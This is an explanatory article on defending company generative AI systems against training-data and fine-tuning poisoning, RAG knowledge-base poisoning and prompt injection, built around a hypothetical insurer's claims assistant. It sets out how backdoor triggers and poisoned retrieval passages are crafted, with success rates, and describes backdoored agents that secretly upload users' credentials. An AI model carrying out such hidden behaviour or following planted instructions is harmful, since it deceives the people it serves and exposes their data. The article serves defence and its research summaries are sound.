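# How companies secure generative AI against poisoning, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks

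## What companies deploy and how attackers can reach it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned from large datasets. Companies use it to answer customers, summarise files, write code and, increasingly, carry out tasks in other software. Most of these business systems are built around a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to an input. The company that trains the model is its developer. The company that uses it, such as a hospital or an insurer, is the deployer, and it usually knows much less about the model than the developer does.

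Securing a generative AI system is partly ordinary computer security, because its servers, networks and passwords can fail in the usual ways. LLMs also bring threats that older security rules did not cover. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters data so that a system that learns from it or consults it misbehaves. In prompt injection, a model treats text as an instruction although the text's source has no authority to give one. Attackers can also tamper with the AI supply chain, meaning the outside models, datasets, software packages, tools and vendors on which a system depends.

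### How the systems work

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process. The developer first pre-trains the model, largely on text from the internet. In its catalogue of attacks on AI, the US standards institute NIST (2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. No team of people could read that much before training. Developers then train the model further on example answers that people have written and on people's rankings of its outputs, so that it follows instructions and refuses some harmful requests.

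A deployer uses the finished model by sending it a prompt, which normally opens with a system prompt of standing instructions about the job, the tone and the limits. Unlike a database, which can show a row to one user and hide it from another, a model has no access control over what it learned in training or what arrives with a request, according to the *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a guide from Amazon Web Services.

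Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the weights, so the style and vocabulary of the examples show up in later output. AWS's *Securing generative AI* warns that a company cannot delete a single record from a fine-tuned model. The company has to remove the record from the examples and run the fine-tuning again.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model information from documents without changing its weights. The application searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and puts the best matches into the prompt with the question. The search often runs on a vector database, which stores each passage as a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings are close together. Editing the documents changes the information available to the model.

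An AI agent is a model that chooses steps and uses tools, such as email, databases or code, to reach a goal. Software sends the model a goal and a list of tools, the model's output names a tool and its inputs, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. This loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, describes an agent as an LLM with tools, outside data sources, memory and planning, and warns that each of these parts gives attackers another way in.

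### Five ways to deploy

A company can only secure the parts it controls. AWS and Microsoft both publish how duties are divided between customer and vendor, and for five common deployments the division is roughly as follows.

| Deployment | What the company controls | What the vendor controls |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot that staff use | What staff type in; blocks on its own network and laptops | The application, the model, the training data, the terms of use |
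| AI features inside bought software | Its own data, staff roles and permissions, the contract it signs | The application, the model, the safety filters |
| RAG application | The application, the system prompt, the documents and who may search them | The model, its training data, its built-in filters |
| Fine-tuned model | The application, the fine-tuning examples, access to the resulting model | The original model and its training data, and usually the hosting |
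| Agent with tools | The choice of tools, the accounts and permissions the agent acts with, the points where a person must approve | The model, and often some of the tools |

In AWS's scheme, a chatbot is public if the company has no agreement with the provider, even if an employee pays for it. The company can block the site or scan outgoing traffic for sensitive data, but an employee on home Wi-Fi or a personal laptop gets around both controls. AI tools that staff use without approval are called shadow AI.

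When a company buys AI software, much of its protection comes from the contract. The customer cannot add controls inside the vendor's product, so it has to read the vendor's design documents and ask for reports from outside auditors. AI features can also appear in software the company has used for years, under an agreement that may not cover them. For products such as Copilot, its AI assistant, Microsoft runs the whole stack, including the model, the plugins and the safety systems, and leaves customers to manage how their staff use it. Microsoft also advises companies to start with finished products like these and to build their own only when those fall short. Microsoft has an interest in selling these products, but the advice makes sense for a company with few specialists, even though the customer can inspect very little of what it buys.

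A company that builds a RAG application owns the software around the model and is responsible for flaws in it. AWS gives the example of a customer-service chatbot whose database includes an internal fraud score. Leaving the score out of the prompt is much safer than instructing the model never to reveal it, because the model cannot leak data it never received. A company that runs the model on its own servers, instead of renting access to it, must also check that the model files are genuine and unaltered. If the company fine-tunes a model, AWS advises treating the result as being as sensitive as the most sensitive record in the training examples.

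Agents fit this ladder badly. AWS puts them on the same rung as RAG applications because the company owns much the same parts in both cases, but agents can reach more systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow gains all the agent's privileges and can change contracts and approve payments, while the activity looks legitimate in the logs. The defence is least privilege, which means giving a user or system only the access its task needs. The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. NIST is drafting separate sets of controls for agents in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, whose title uses the US government's new official term for AI.

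### One request, from start to finish

A hypothetical insurer gives its claims staff an AI assistant that runs on a vendor-hosted model. The insurer has fine-tuned the model on past letters to customers so that drafts follow the house style. For each claim, the assistant retrieves policy documents and the customer's emails. It can also draft a payment, which waits in the payment system until a claims handler releases it. The assistant is a RAG application, a fine-tuned model and an agent, so the insurer has the duties that come with each.

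A claims handler asks the AI assistant to summarise a water-damage claim, write a reply and prepare the payment. The request crosses several trust boundaries, which are points where content or commands pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted component.

1. **The user.** The handler's request enters the application. There is a trust boundary here, and the application guards it by checking who the handler is and which claims that person may open.
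2. **The system prompt.** The application puts the insurer's standing instructions in front of the request. The insurer wrote them, so nothing less trusted comes in at this point. They are not a secret, however: AWS advises designers to assume that a user can get to see the entire prompt.
3. **The retrieved text.** The application adds passages from the policy library and from the customer's emails. This is a boundary with two very different sources behind it. Insurance staff wrote the policies, while anybody who knows the claims address can send an email.
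4. **The model.** The assembled prompt goes to the vendor's servers and a reply comes back. Customer data crosses the boundary in one direction. In the other comes text from a model that the insurer tuned but did not build and cannot fully inspect.
5. **The tool call.** The reply names the payment tool, a payee and an amount, and the application turns that text into an action. This boundary runs between the model and the payment system. AWS recommends passing the user's identity along with every such call, so that the payment system itself can refuse anything the handler has no right to do.
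6. **The tool's answer.** The payment system's response goes into the next prompt. That is another inbound boundary, since a tool can return any text at all, including instructions.
7. **The output.** The handler receives a summary, a letter and a draft payment. Here the boundary lies between the system and a person who may act on it, and a second one follows when the letter goes out to the customer.

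Retrieved text is the most difficult of these crossings because the system prompt, request, policy wording and customer email all reach the model as one run of text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current LLMs enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. They only predict the next token. The insurer can separate its own instructions from a stranger's email on its diagram, but the model will not enforce that separation, so the software around the model has to.

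David C passes on a rule for doing this, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. A customer cannot draft payments from the insurer's account, so the rule, taken literally, forbids the assistant from drafting a payment while a customer's email is in the prompt. But reading customers' emails and drafting payments in response is much of the reason for having the assistant. The insurer can split the work so that the part that processes emails has no access to payments, or it can accept some risk and rely on the handler's approval. That approval is a weaker check than it might seem, because the handler relies on a summary written by the same model.

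*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) reports on a survey of over 300 security professionals. Their most common worries included the data an agent handles as it runs (prompts, retrieved content and memory) and the credentials it acts with. In the insurer's case, these are the emails and the assistant's account on the payment system.

### Who might attack, and where

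A threat model lists who might attack a system, what they can reach, and what harm they could do. One entry for the insurer might be a customer with a small genuine claim who wants a larger payment and can send emails and attachments but cannot log in to anything. Others might be an employee who can edit the policy library, and a stranger who publishes a software package that the insurer's programmers install. These entries are useful partly because they rule out some routes of attack. The customer cannot touch the payment system directly, so they can get a larger payment only by influencing how the assistant or the handler interprets an email.

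NIST similarly sorts attackers by what they can control: training data, the documents and web pages a system reads while running, the model itself, or only their own queries. Poisoning, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks differ in which of these the attacker controls.

Poisoning corrupts data that the system learns from or consults, which at the insurer means the past letters and the policy library. The attacker may plant the bad data months before anything goes wrong. A bad example among the letters keeps affecting the model until the insurer removes it and repeats the fine-tuning.

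In prompt injection, the attacker manipulates the text that the model processes as it runs. The injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives inside content such as an email. Indirect injection doesn't require the attacker to have an account or break into the system.

A supply-chain attack compromises components before they reach the insurer. The target could be the vendor's model, a software package, a connector to the mail system or the vendor's staff accounts. The insurer has the least visibility into this route of attack.

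Poisoning and indirect prompt injection can overlap. Suppose somebody slips a page into the insurer's policy library. If the page misstates the excess on flood claims, the assistant will quote the wrong figure to customers. This is only poisoning, because the page contains no instruction. If the page tells the assistant to treat every flood claim as approved, it is both poisoning and indirect prompt injection. NIST lists the poisoning of a RAG system's documents as a technique of indirect prompt injection. OWASP, a community project that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has separate entries in its 2026 list for prompt injection, for data and model poisoning, and for weaknesses in vector databases, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. For the insurer, the remedy matters more than the label. A filter that looks for hidden commands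 will miss the false flood figure, whereas tight control over who can edit the library helps against both pages.

Supply-chain attacks also overlap with poisoning and prompt injection. A model can arrive with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and poisoned data at the developer may have caused it. NIST points to research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and extra safety training, so the insurer cannot count on its own tuning on old letters to remove one. A compromised tool can return text that contains an instruction, so a supply-chain attack can also lead to prompt injection. The insurer's security review will start from its threat model, which is therefore better organised by the places an attacker can write to than by the names of attacks. The claims mailbox is one such place, and a single email to it can carry both a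 false invoice for the handler and an instruction for the model.

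## Poisoned training and fine-tuning data

Training adjusts a model's weights to make each next token in the training text more likely. If an unusual phrase comes before an unusual answer in some of the texts, the model learns to give that answer after the phrase, and the phrase becomes the trigger for a backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small worked example. An engineer fine-tunes a model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, an attacker puts the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user. After training, the model still answers Lima when a user suggests Quito, but it answers Quito if the user also types the phrase before the question.

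The clean examples keep the backdoor hidden. They give correct answers to questions without the trigger phrase, so the model can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples only by making its answer depend on the phrase. This model answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly with or without the backdoor, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to notice anything.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with varying numbers of clean and poisoned examples. The poisoned examples trained the model to make an extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models wrongly made this call on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean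 ones.

Clean data can help a backdoor form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took small sets of poisoned examples that failed to teach a backdoor by themselves and mixed them with clean examples of the same task and format. The mixture produced a reliable backdoor. Their explanation, worked out on a toy model, is that the poisoned examples alone don't show whether the odd behaviour goes with the task, the format or the trigger, and the clean examples rule out the task and the format.

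### The 250-document result

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of a model's pre-training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, and the number grows with the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

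The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the efficient ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each model's training data. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

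The attack aimed to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To measure success, the team had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, so random words score higher than fluent prose. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200.

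The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens (13 billion × 20) used to train the largest model, or about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, a share more than twenty times larger, but the attack worked about equally well on both models.

Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour by further training an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

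Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless three trigger words followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. In a German-switching test on GPT-3.5-turbo, run through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the whole dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. The attack needed 90 examples at the lowest setting and 20 at the highest.

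Later clean training weakened these backdoors, though unevenly. More clean pre-training slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Training on the opposite behaviour worked fastest, and about 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%. A real defender would find this harder, since the researchers knew that the backdoor involved German.

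### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

A model that prints gibberish is a nuisance, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with the 520 billion, 40 times as many, of the model in NIST's estimate of training data. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that earlier research found it harder to plant vulnerable code or bypass safety training than to cause gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly cautions that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

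Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built agents with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that run commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pre-training text. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from an attacker's server. They then trained the models on clean data for instruction following, safety and tool use.

When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived all the clean training. The victim's own request could trigger it by including an ordinary file path that contained an AI company's name. Given 32 tries on prompts with such a path, the largest agent produced the command at least once 92.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string in unrelated text, the largest agent's rate was 10.5%.

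With 250 documents, the attack didn't work in any run. With 2,500, it worked on 1.4% of prompts in one run of the largest model with the rare string. So 250 documents are enough for a simple backdoor, but the evidence doesn't show that they are enough to hijack an agent. The results also don't fit well with the idea that the number of documents needed is constant across models. The same 50,000 documents gave a 20.8% success rate in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter one, which had trained on more text. Each figure comes from a single run, though, and results varied widely between runs.

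In fine-tuning, the evidence is stronger that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, although the number needed varies. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), about 50 poisoned examples were enough to make models comply with harmful requests, across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Pallakonda and colleagues' hidden credential upload failed with 750 or fewer examples, even when those 750 made up 49% of the data, and often succeeded from about 1,000. However, according to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), general damage to a model's quality grows with the poisoned share of its pre-training text, so adding clean text does dilute it.

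The researchers in these experiments could put poison straight into the data, but attackers have to find a way to get it there. Anthropic argues that this access has always limited them more than the number of poisoned documents. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed two ways to get it. Many datasets are lists of web addresses, some on expired domains, and anyone who buys those domains can change what later users download. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, puts the cost at $60 for one dataset and about $1,000 for many others. The other way was to edit Wikipedia just before one of its scheduled snapshots, so that the edits got into the published copy before volunteers could undo them. An attacker could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

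Web comments give attackers a wider way into training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planted comments to estimate how many would reach a training set. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comment sections. Standard text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tried would carry a planted comment into the training set. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is within reach of automated commenting.

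Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, this step removed gibberish poison, the kind used in the 250-document experiments, but about two-thirds of false claims remained.

The two 2026 studies disagree about whether larger models keep more of what was planted in them. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean instruction training, the larger models kept less of it, with under 15% remaining at 709 million parameters, compared with about 40% at 65 million. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more. The results may differ because the brand preference had no trigger, so ordinary training could overwrite it, while the rule planted in Hu and colleagues' agents went unused throughout the clean training. Nobody has tested either effect at the size of the models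 that companies rent.

### What the vendor passes on and what the company adds

The hypothetical insurer from the previous section rents a model and fine-tunes it on past letters to customers. Both the model's original training data and the letters could be poisoned, but the insurer can do much more to protect the letters.

The insurer inherits any poisoned text in the vendor's pre-training data, which it cannot see or remove. Its own fine-tuning may not remove a resulting backdoor. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a planted behaviour still worked more than half the time after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of good and bad mathematical reasoning, and the fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores on ordinary tests. The insurer can choose its vendor, ask what the vendor does to filter data, and limit the damage a misbehaving model could do. Tampered model files can also carry a backdoor, but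 they call for different checks.

The insurer creates the other problem itself by fine-tuning the model. Judging by these experiments, an attacker would need roughly 50 to 1,000 bad records to poison the fine-tuning, and would not need access to the wider web. But the insurer holds the whole dataset, knows where it came from and can search it.

A poisoned example needs both a trigger and a bad answer, so the insurer can ask who could supply both. If the examples pair customers' emails with the replies, a customer can plant a phrase in an email but does not write the reply. A claims handler writes replies, and so might a contractor hired to clean up or label the letters. Souly and colleagues mention outside contractors as a possible route, but note that researchers have studied it less than the public web. A fraud ring could also supply both, without an insider, by using the same odd wording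 in many claims that the insurer goes on to pay. This attack would be slow because it would take dozens of successful claims.

Reading the letters one at a time is a weak defence, because each poisoned letter can look like a slightly generous decision. Clarke and colleagues warn that judging examples in isolation underestimates what a model will learn from a dataset. A better check is to search the whole set for unusual phrases that recur alongside unusual outcomes, and to see whether those records share an author. A company should also ask whether it needs fine-tuning. If the insurer only wants a house style, a few approved letters in the prompt might do, and they could be replaced in a minute. Documents that a system reads without training on them can also be poisoned, but their effect ends once they are removed.

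### Records, hashes and certificates

The most detailed official advice on poisoned training and fine-tuning data is the guidance the NSA wrote in May 2025 with CISA (the US civilian cyber agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Each of its main controls leaves different gaps.

| Control | What the agencies advise | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Log where each item came from and every change to it, in a signed ledger that allows additions but no edits | A bad record from a trusted source |
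| Hash | Compute a short code from the data, recompute it after every download or transfer, and discard anything that no longer matches | Poison that was already there when somebody took the first hash |
| Digital signature | Have each person who changes the data sign the new version | Changes by a dishonest insider, whose signature is genuine |
| Check before ingestion | Inspect a dataset for malicious or false material before storing it, then sign it | Poisoned examples that look ordinary |
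| Provider certification | Require a formal statement that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data | Compromised data that the provider does not know about |

Most of these controls show whether data has changed and who changed it. They stop an attacker from replacing the insurer's letters the night before a training run, and the agencies advise aborting the run if the database fails its certificate check. They cannot show that a letter was honest when the insurer filed it. But if the insurer later learns that an employee was taking bribes, a provenance record lets it find and remove every letter that person wrote, then repeat the fine-tuning. Without the record, it might have to discard the whole dataset.

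Later experiments have undercut the agencies' suggestion to add enough clean data to outnumber a few poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months after the advice appeared, Souly and colleagues showed that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data had almost no effect on backdoors, and some kinds of clean data can strengthen the trigger. The advice still makes sense against poison that degrades a model's general quality.

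The agencies also suggest that abrupt changes in a system's accuracy point to an attacker and gradual ones to natural drift, but a working backdoor doesn't change accuracy until someone triggers it.

A model provider could truthfully sign the statement in the guidance for web-scale data, even after checking very little of it, because the statement covers only "known compromised data". Certifying that the data is clean would be harder to do truthfully. The agencies concede that crawled web pages have no trusted curator and no original copy to hash, and they call filtering at this scale a best-effort endeavour.

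Best-effort filtering may fall short. If an attacker gets 2,500 poisoned documents into a crawl and the provider's filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain. Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough for a simple backdoor at every model size they tested. Missing a few poisoned pages may therefore do more harm than wrongly discarding good ones, which a provider has plenty of.

A certificate is still worth asking for, because it records the provider's claim and gives the customer evidence to cite if the provider turns out to have known of a problem. The guidance also includes a more useful request, for a description of the provider's filtering and test results that show how well it works. An insurer can use that information to compare two vendors.

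### Searching for a trigger nobody knows

A company that cannot certify its data could in principle test the finished model instead, but ordinary tests do not help. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. Pallakonda and colleagues found no difference on 18 benchmarks that would reveal the poisoning, and at the standard setting their agents' replies to users never mentioned the stolen credentials.

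Specialised methods look for traces of the poison. Between 2020 and 2025 IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a programme on this problem called TrojAI. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is quick but becomes less effective on large models. The other works backwards from bad behaviour to find an input that causes it. This second approach did better in the programme's competitions but takes a lot of computing, and LLMs have too many possible inputs for it to be feasible. They call LLMs an unsolved challenge, and add that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that it is gone.

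Newer detection methods do well on simple triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a scanner for models with public weights. The method relies on models memorising some of their poisoned examples, so text sampled without a prompt may reveal the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger.

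Detectors that monitor a model's internal activity as it runs have a similar weakness. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), they scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Most did worse on a trigger that depended on context, and an attacker can choose that kind.

Pallakonda and colleagues detected their own backdoor in three ways. Two require access to the weights: sampling the model at very random settings until it makes the malicious call, and comparing its weights with those of a clean model trained by the same recipe. The insurer rents its model and can do neither. The third is a monitor that screens each tool call before it runs. A small, fast classifier passes suspicious calls to a slower model, which checks whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor stopped every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73%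 of legitimate ones, or about 17 false alarms for every 1,000 legitimate calls. Every malicious call in the test was the same upload, though, so the perfect detection rate may not carry over to other attacks.

The monitor can work without information about the trigger because it checks only the action. The insurer can apply the same idea without AI by having its payment system block payments to anyone not named in the claim file.

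## Poisoned documents in company knowledge bases and agent memory

A RAG system searches its documents for every question, so an attacker who can add a document may change the answers the same day, without waiting for a training run. Whether the attack works depends on how the system chooses the few passages it passes to the model.

### How a passage reaches the prompt

The software first cuts each document into chunks, often about 100 words long. Mu, Hu and colleagues note in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) that large chunks blur the main point and small ones break up the meaning. A separate embedding model, much smaller than the LLM, then turns each chunk into a vector, the list of numbers that the search uses.

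When a user asks a question, an embedding model turns that into a vector too, and the software scores every chunk against it:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

Q is the question, T is a chunk, and f and g are the embedding models for questions and chunks, which are often the same model. Sim measures how close the two vectors are. It is often the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of the vectors, so only their direction counts.

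Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about flood excesses has the vector (0.8, 0.6). A page on flood cover at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, while a page on travel cover at (0, 1) scores 0.6. The software sorts the chunks by score and puts the top k into the prompt, where k is a setting, often 5 or 10. Some systems add a keyword search or a reranker, a slower model that re-sorts the shortlist.

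The formula's result does not depend on who wrote a chunk or whether it is true, so a false page about flood excesses can score as high as the real one, or higher.

### Five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions a planted text must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the text must score high enough to be among the top k passages retrieved for the attacker's chosen question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer when the planted text is its only context. A text that meets the second condition is more likely to produce that answer when other passages are retrieved with it.

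The researchers built each text from two parts, one for each condition. They had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words that stated the false answer as fact, then pasted the target question in front of it, because a copy of the question is the closest match to it. An attacker can do this without seeing the database, the search software or the model.

PoisonedRAG tested its attack on three public collections. Natural Questions and HotpotQA contain 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO contains 8.8 million from the web. Each test used 100 questions with short factual answers, a chosen wrong answer to each question, and five planted texts per question. The system retrieved five passages, and an attack succeeded if the reply contained the wrong answer. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and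 91% on MS-MARCO. Without the attack, the same system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

Both conditions mattered. On Natural Questions, planting only copies of the question succeeded 3% of the time, although the system always retrieved the copies, compared with 69% for planting only the false passages.

Five planted texts make up 0.0005% of a knowledge base of one million documents. Falsifying the answers to 100 questions would take 500 texts, or 0.05%. A bigger collection gives little protection, because a planted text competes only with passages that resemble the same question. When Zou and colleagues repeated the test on 21 million passages of Wikipedia, the attack still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

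The share of retrieved passages that are planted matters much more. When the system retrieves five passages, five planted texts can fill the whole set. When it retrieved 50, planted texts made up about a tenth of the context, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the attack. Out of 1,000 unrelated questions, 0.3% brought up a planted text, and none of the answers changed.

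### Fewer documents, better disguised

Five near-identical passages that each open with the same question are easy to spot, so later attacks use fewer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attack to one planted text per question, which described the true answer as out of date. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) expanded this into a short story that acknowledges the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it, and names several authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. At the insurer, the planted page might say that the flood excess was £250 until a review, approved by the regulator and the underwriting committee, changed it.

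Lu and colleagues tested four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The ToxicRAG attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG, limited to one document, succeeded on 22% to 46% across the three datasets.

However, the main tests searched only part of each collection. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed at most 127 clean passages alongside 100 planted ones, so nearly half the index was poison. The MS-MARCO test had 9,139 clean passages, which is closer to a small company's knowledge base, and attack success was lowest there. In a test on HotpotQA with up to 100,000 passages, ToxicRAG's success varied less with collection size than that of the simpler "out of date" attack, but the researchers ran this test only once.

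*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that splits a false answer between two documents. In its example, one document says that Argentina won at the 2016 Olympics, and the other says that the winner at those Olympics also won the 2018 World Cup. A model that reads both can wrongly conclude that Argentina, rather than France, won the World Cup. Neither document makes that claim on its own, so a filter that inspects one document at a time has little to detect.

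When two of the ten retrieved passages were planted, this attack succeeded against Gemini-2.0-Flash on 88% of questions from Natural Questions, 90% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS-MARCO. Better reasoning seems to make a model more vulnerable to it. Against Llama-2-7B, an older and much smaller model, the attack succeeded on only 46% of questions from Natural Questions.

Much of this success came from labels that the researchers attached to the documents, such as a tag claiming that the system had verified the text. Without the labels, the success rate against Gemini fell to between 40% and 66%. The attack tunes its labels by sending the target system up to 25 trial queries per question. An outsider could send these queries to a public customer chatbot but not to the insurer's internal claims assistant.

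### Whether the results carry over to companies

Published success rates fall when tests become more realistic. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) re-ran the PoisonedRAG attack with one planted document instead of five, a different model, and a stricter judge that checked whether the reply endorsed the false answer. The attack succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 97% in the original test.

Real systems also split documents into chunks at points the attacker cannot predict, and users phrase questions in their own way. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that chunking badly weakened earlier attacks, and that rewording the question cut their success by a further 40% to 50%. Zou and colleagues had found a much smaller drop from rewording, of 6 to 12 percentage points, probably because they planted five texts per question, so the attack could still succeed if some of them failed.

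Chunking and rewording may not protect a company for long, though. Hu and colleagues trained a small model to write planted texts that still work when the software splits them or the user rewords the question. One text of about 30 words succeeded on 88% of questions about a long document collection, compared with 54% for the best earlier attack, and rewording reduced its success rate by only 7%. The attacker had no access to the target system. Success rates ranged from 86% to 92% across the models tested, including Gemini-2.5-Pro.

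The subject matter may also affect how often attacks succeed. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested a different attack on a collection of technical security questions and found that only 11% of attempts succeeded, though that pilot had nine cases. It also found that combining keyword search with vector search cut one attack's retrieval rate from 38% to 0% over 50 cases. But that attack was tuned to the vector model, and a planted text that repeats the user's question would do well in a keyword search too.

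Companies may be easier targets than these experiments suggest, because most of the experiments used public facts. Models have often learned such facts in training, so a planted page might not change their answers. But no model has learned the insurer's flood excess from the web, so only the genuine page contradicts the planted one.

None of these experiments attacked a company's working knowledge base, and all of them let the attacker add documents. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) lists this write access among the field's common assumptions. At a real company, the attacker has to get that access first, and the company has a good deal of control over how hard that is.

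*DenialRAG* (2026) lists public and private routes for getting poisoned documents into a knowledge base. The public routes are Wikipedia edits, indexed web pages and search-engine manipulation. The private ones are company wikis, shared documentation and imported third-party content. *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open RAG System* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, adds help-desk tickets and customer feedback.

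| Route | Who can write | What the attacker still needs | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Anyone | The system must collect or search that page, and the page must outrank others | A list of approved sites |
| Customer emails and tickets | Anyone who knows the address | The message must be searchable when other people ask questions | Search limited to that customer's own file |
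| Shared drives and wikis | Many staff and contractors, or anyone with a stolen login | An indexed folder with loose editing rights | Indexing only named folders, each with few editors |
| Official documents | A few employees | Dishonesty, or a compromised account | A second person's approval and a version history |

Customer emails are the insurer's easiest source for an attacker to write to, but not necessarily the most dangerous. If the assistant searches just the emails in the open claim, a customer can mislead it only about that claim. If the insurer puts all past emails into one searchable collection so that the assistant can draw on similar cases, any customer can influence answers about other customers' claims. The questions are also easy to guess, since an attacker can be fairly sure that somebody will ask about the flood excess.

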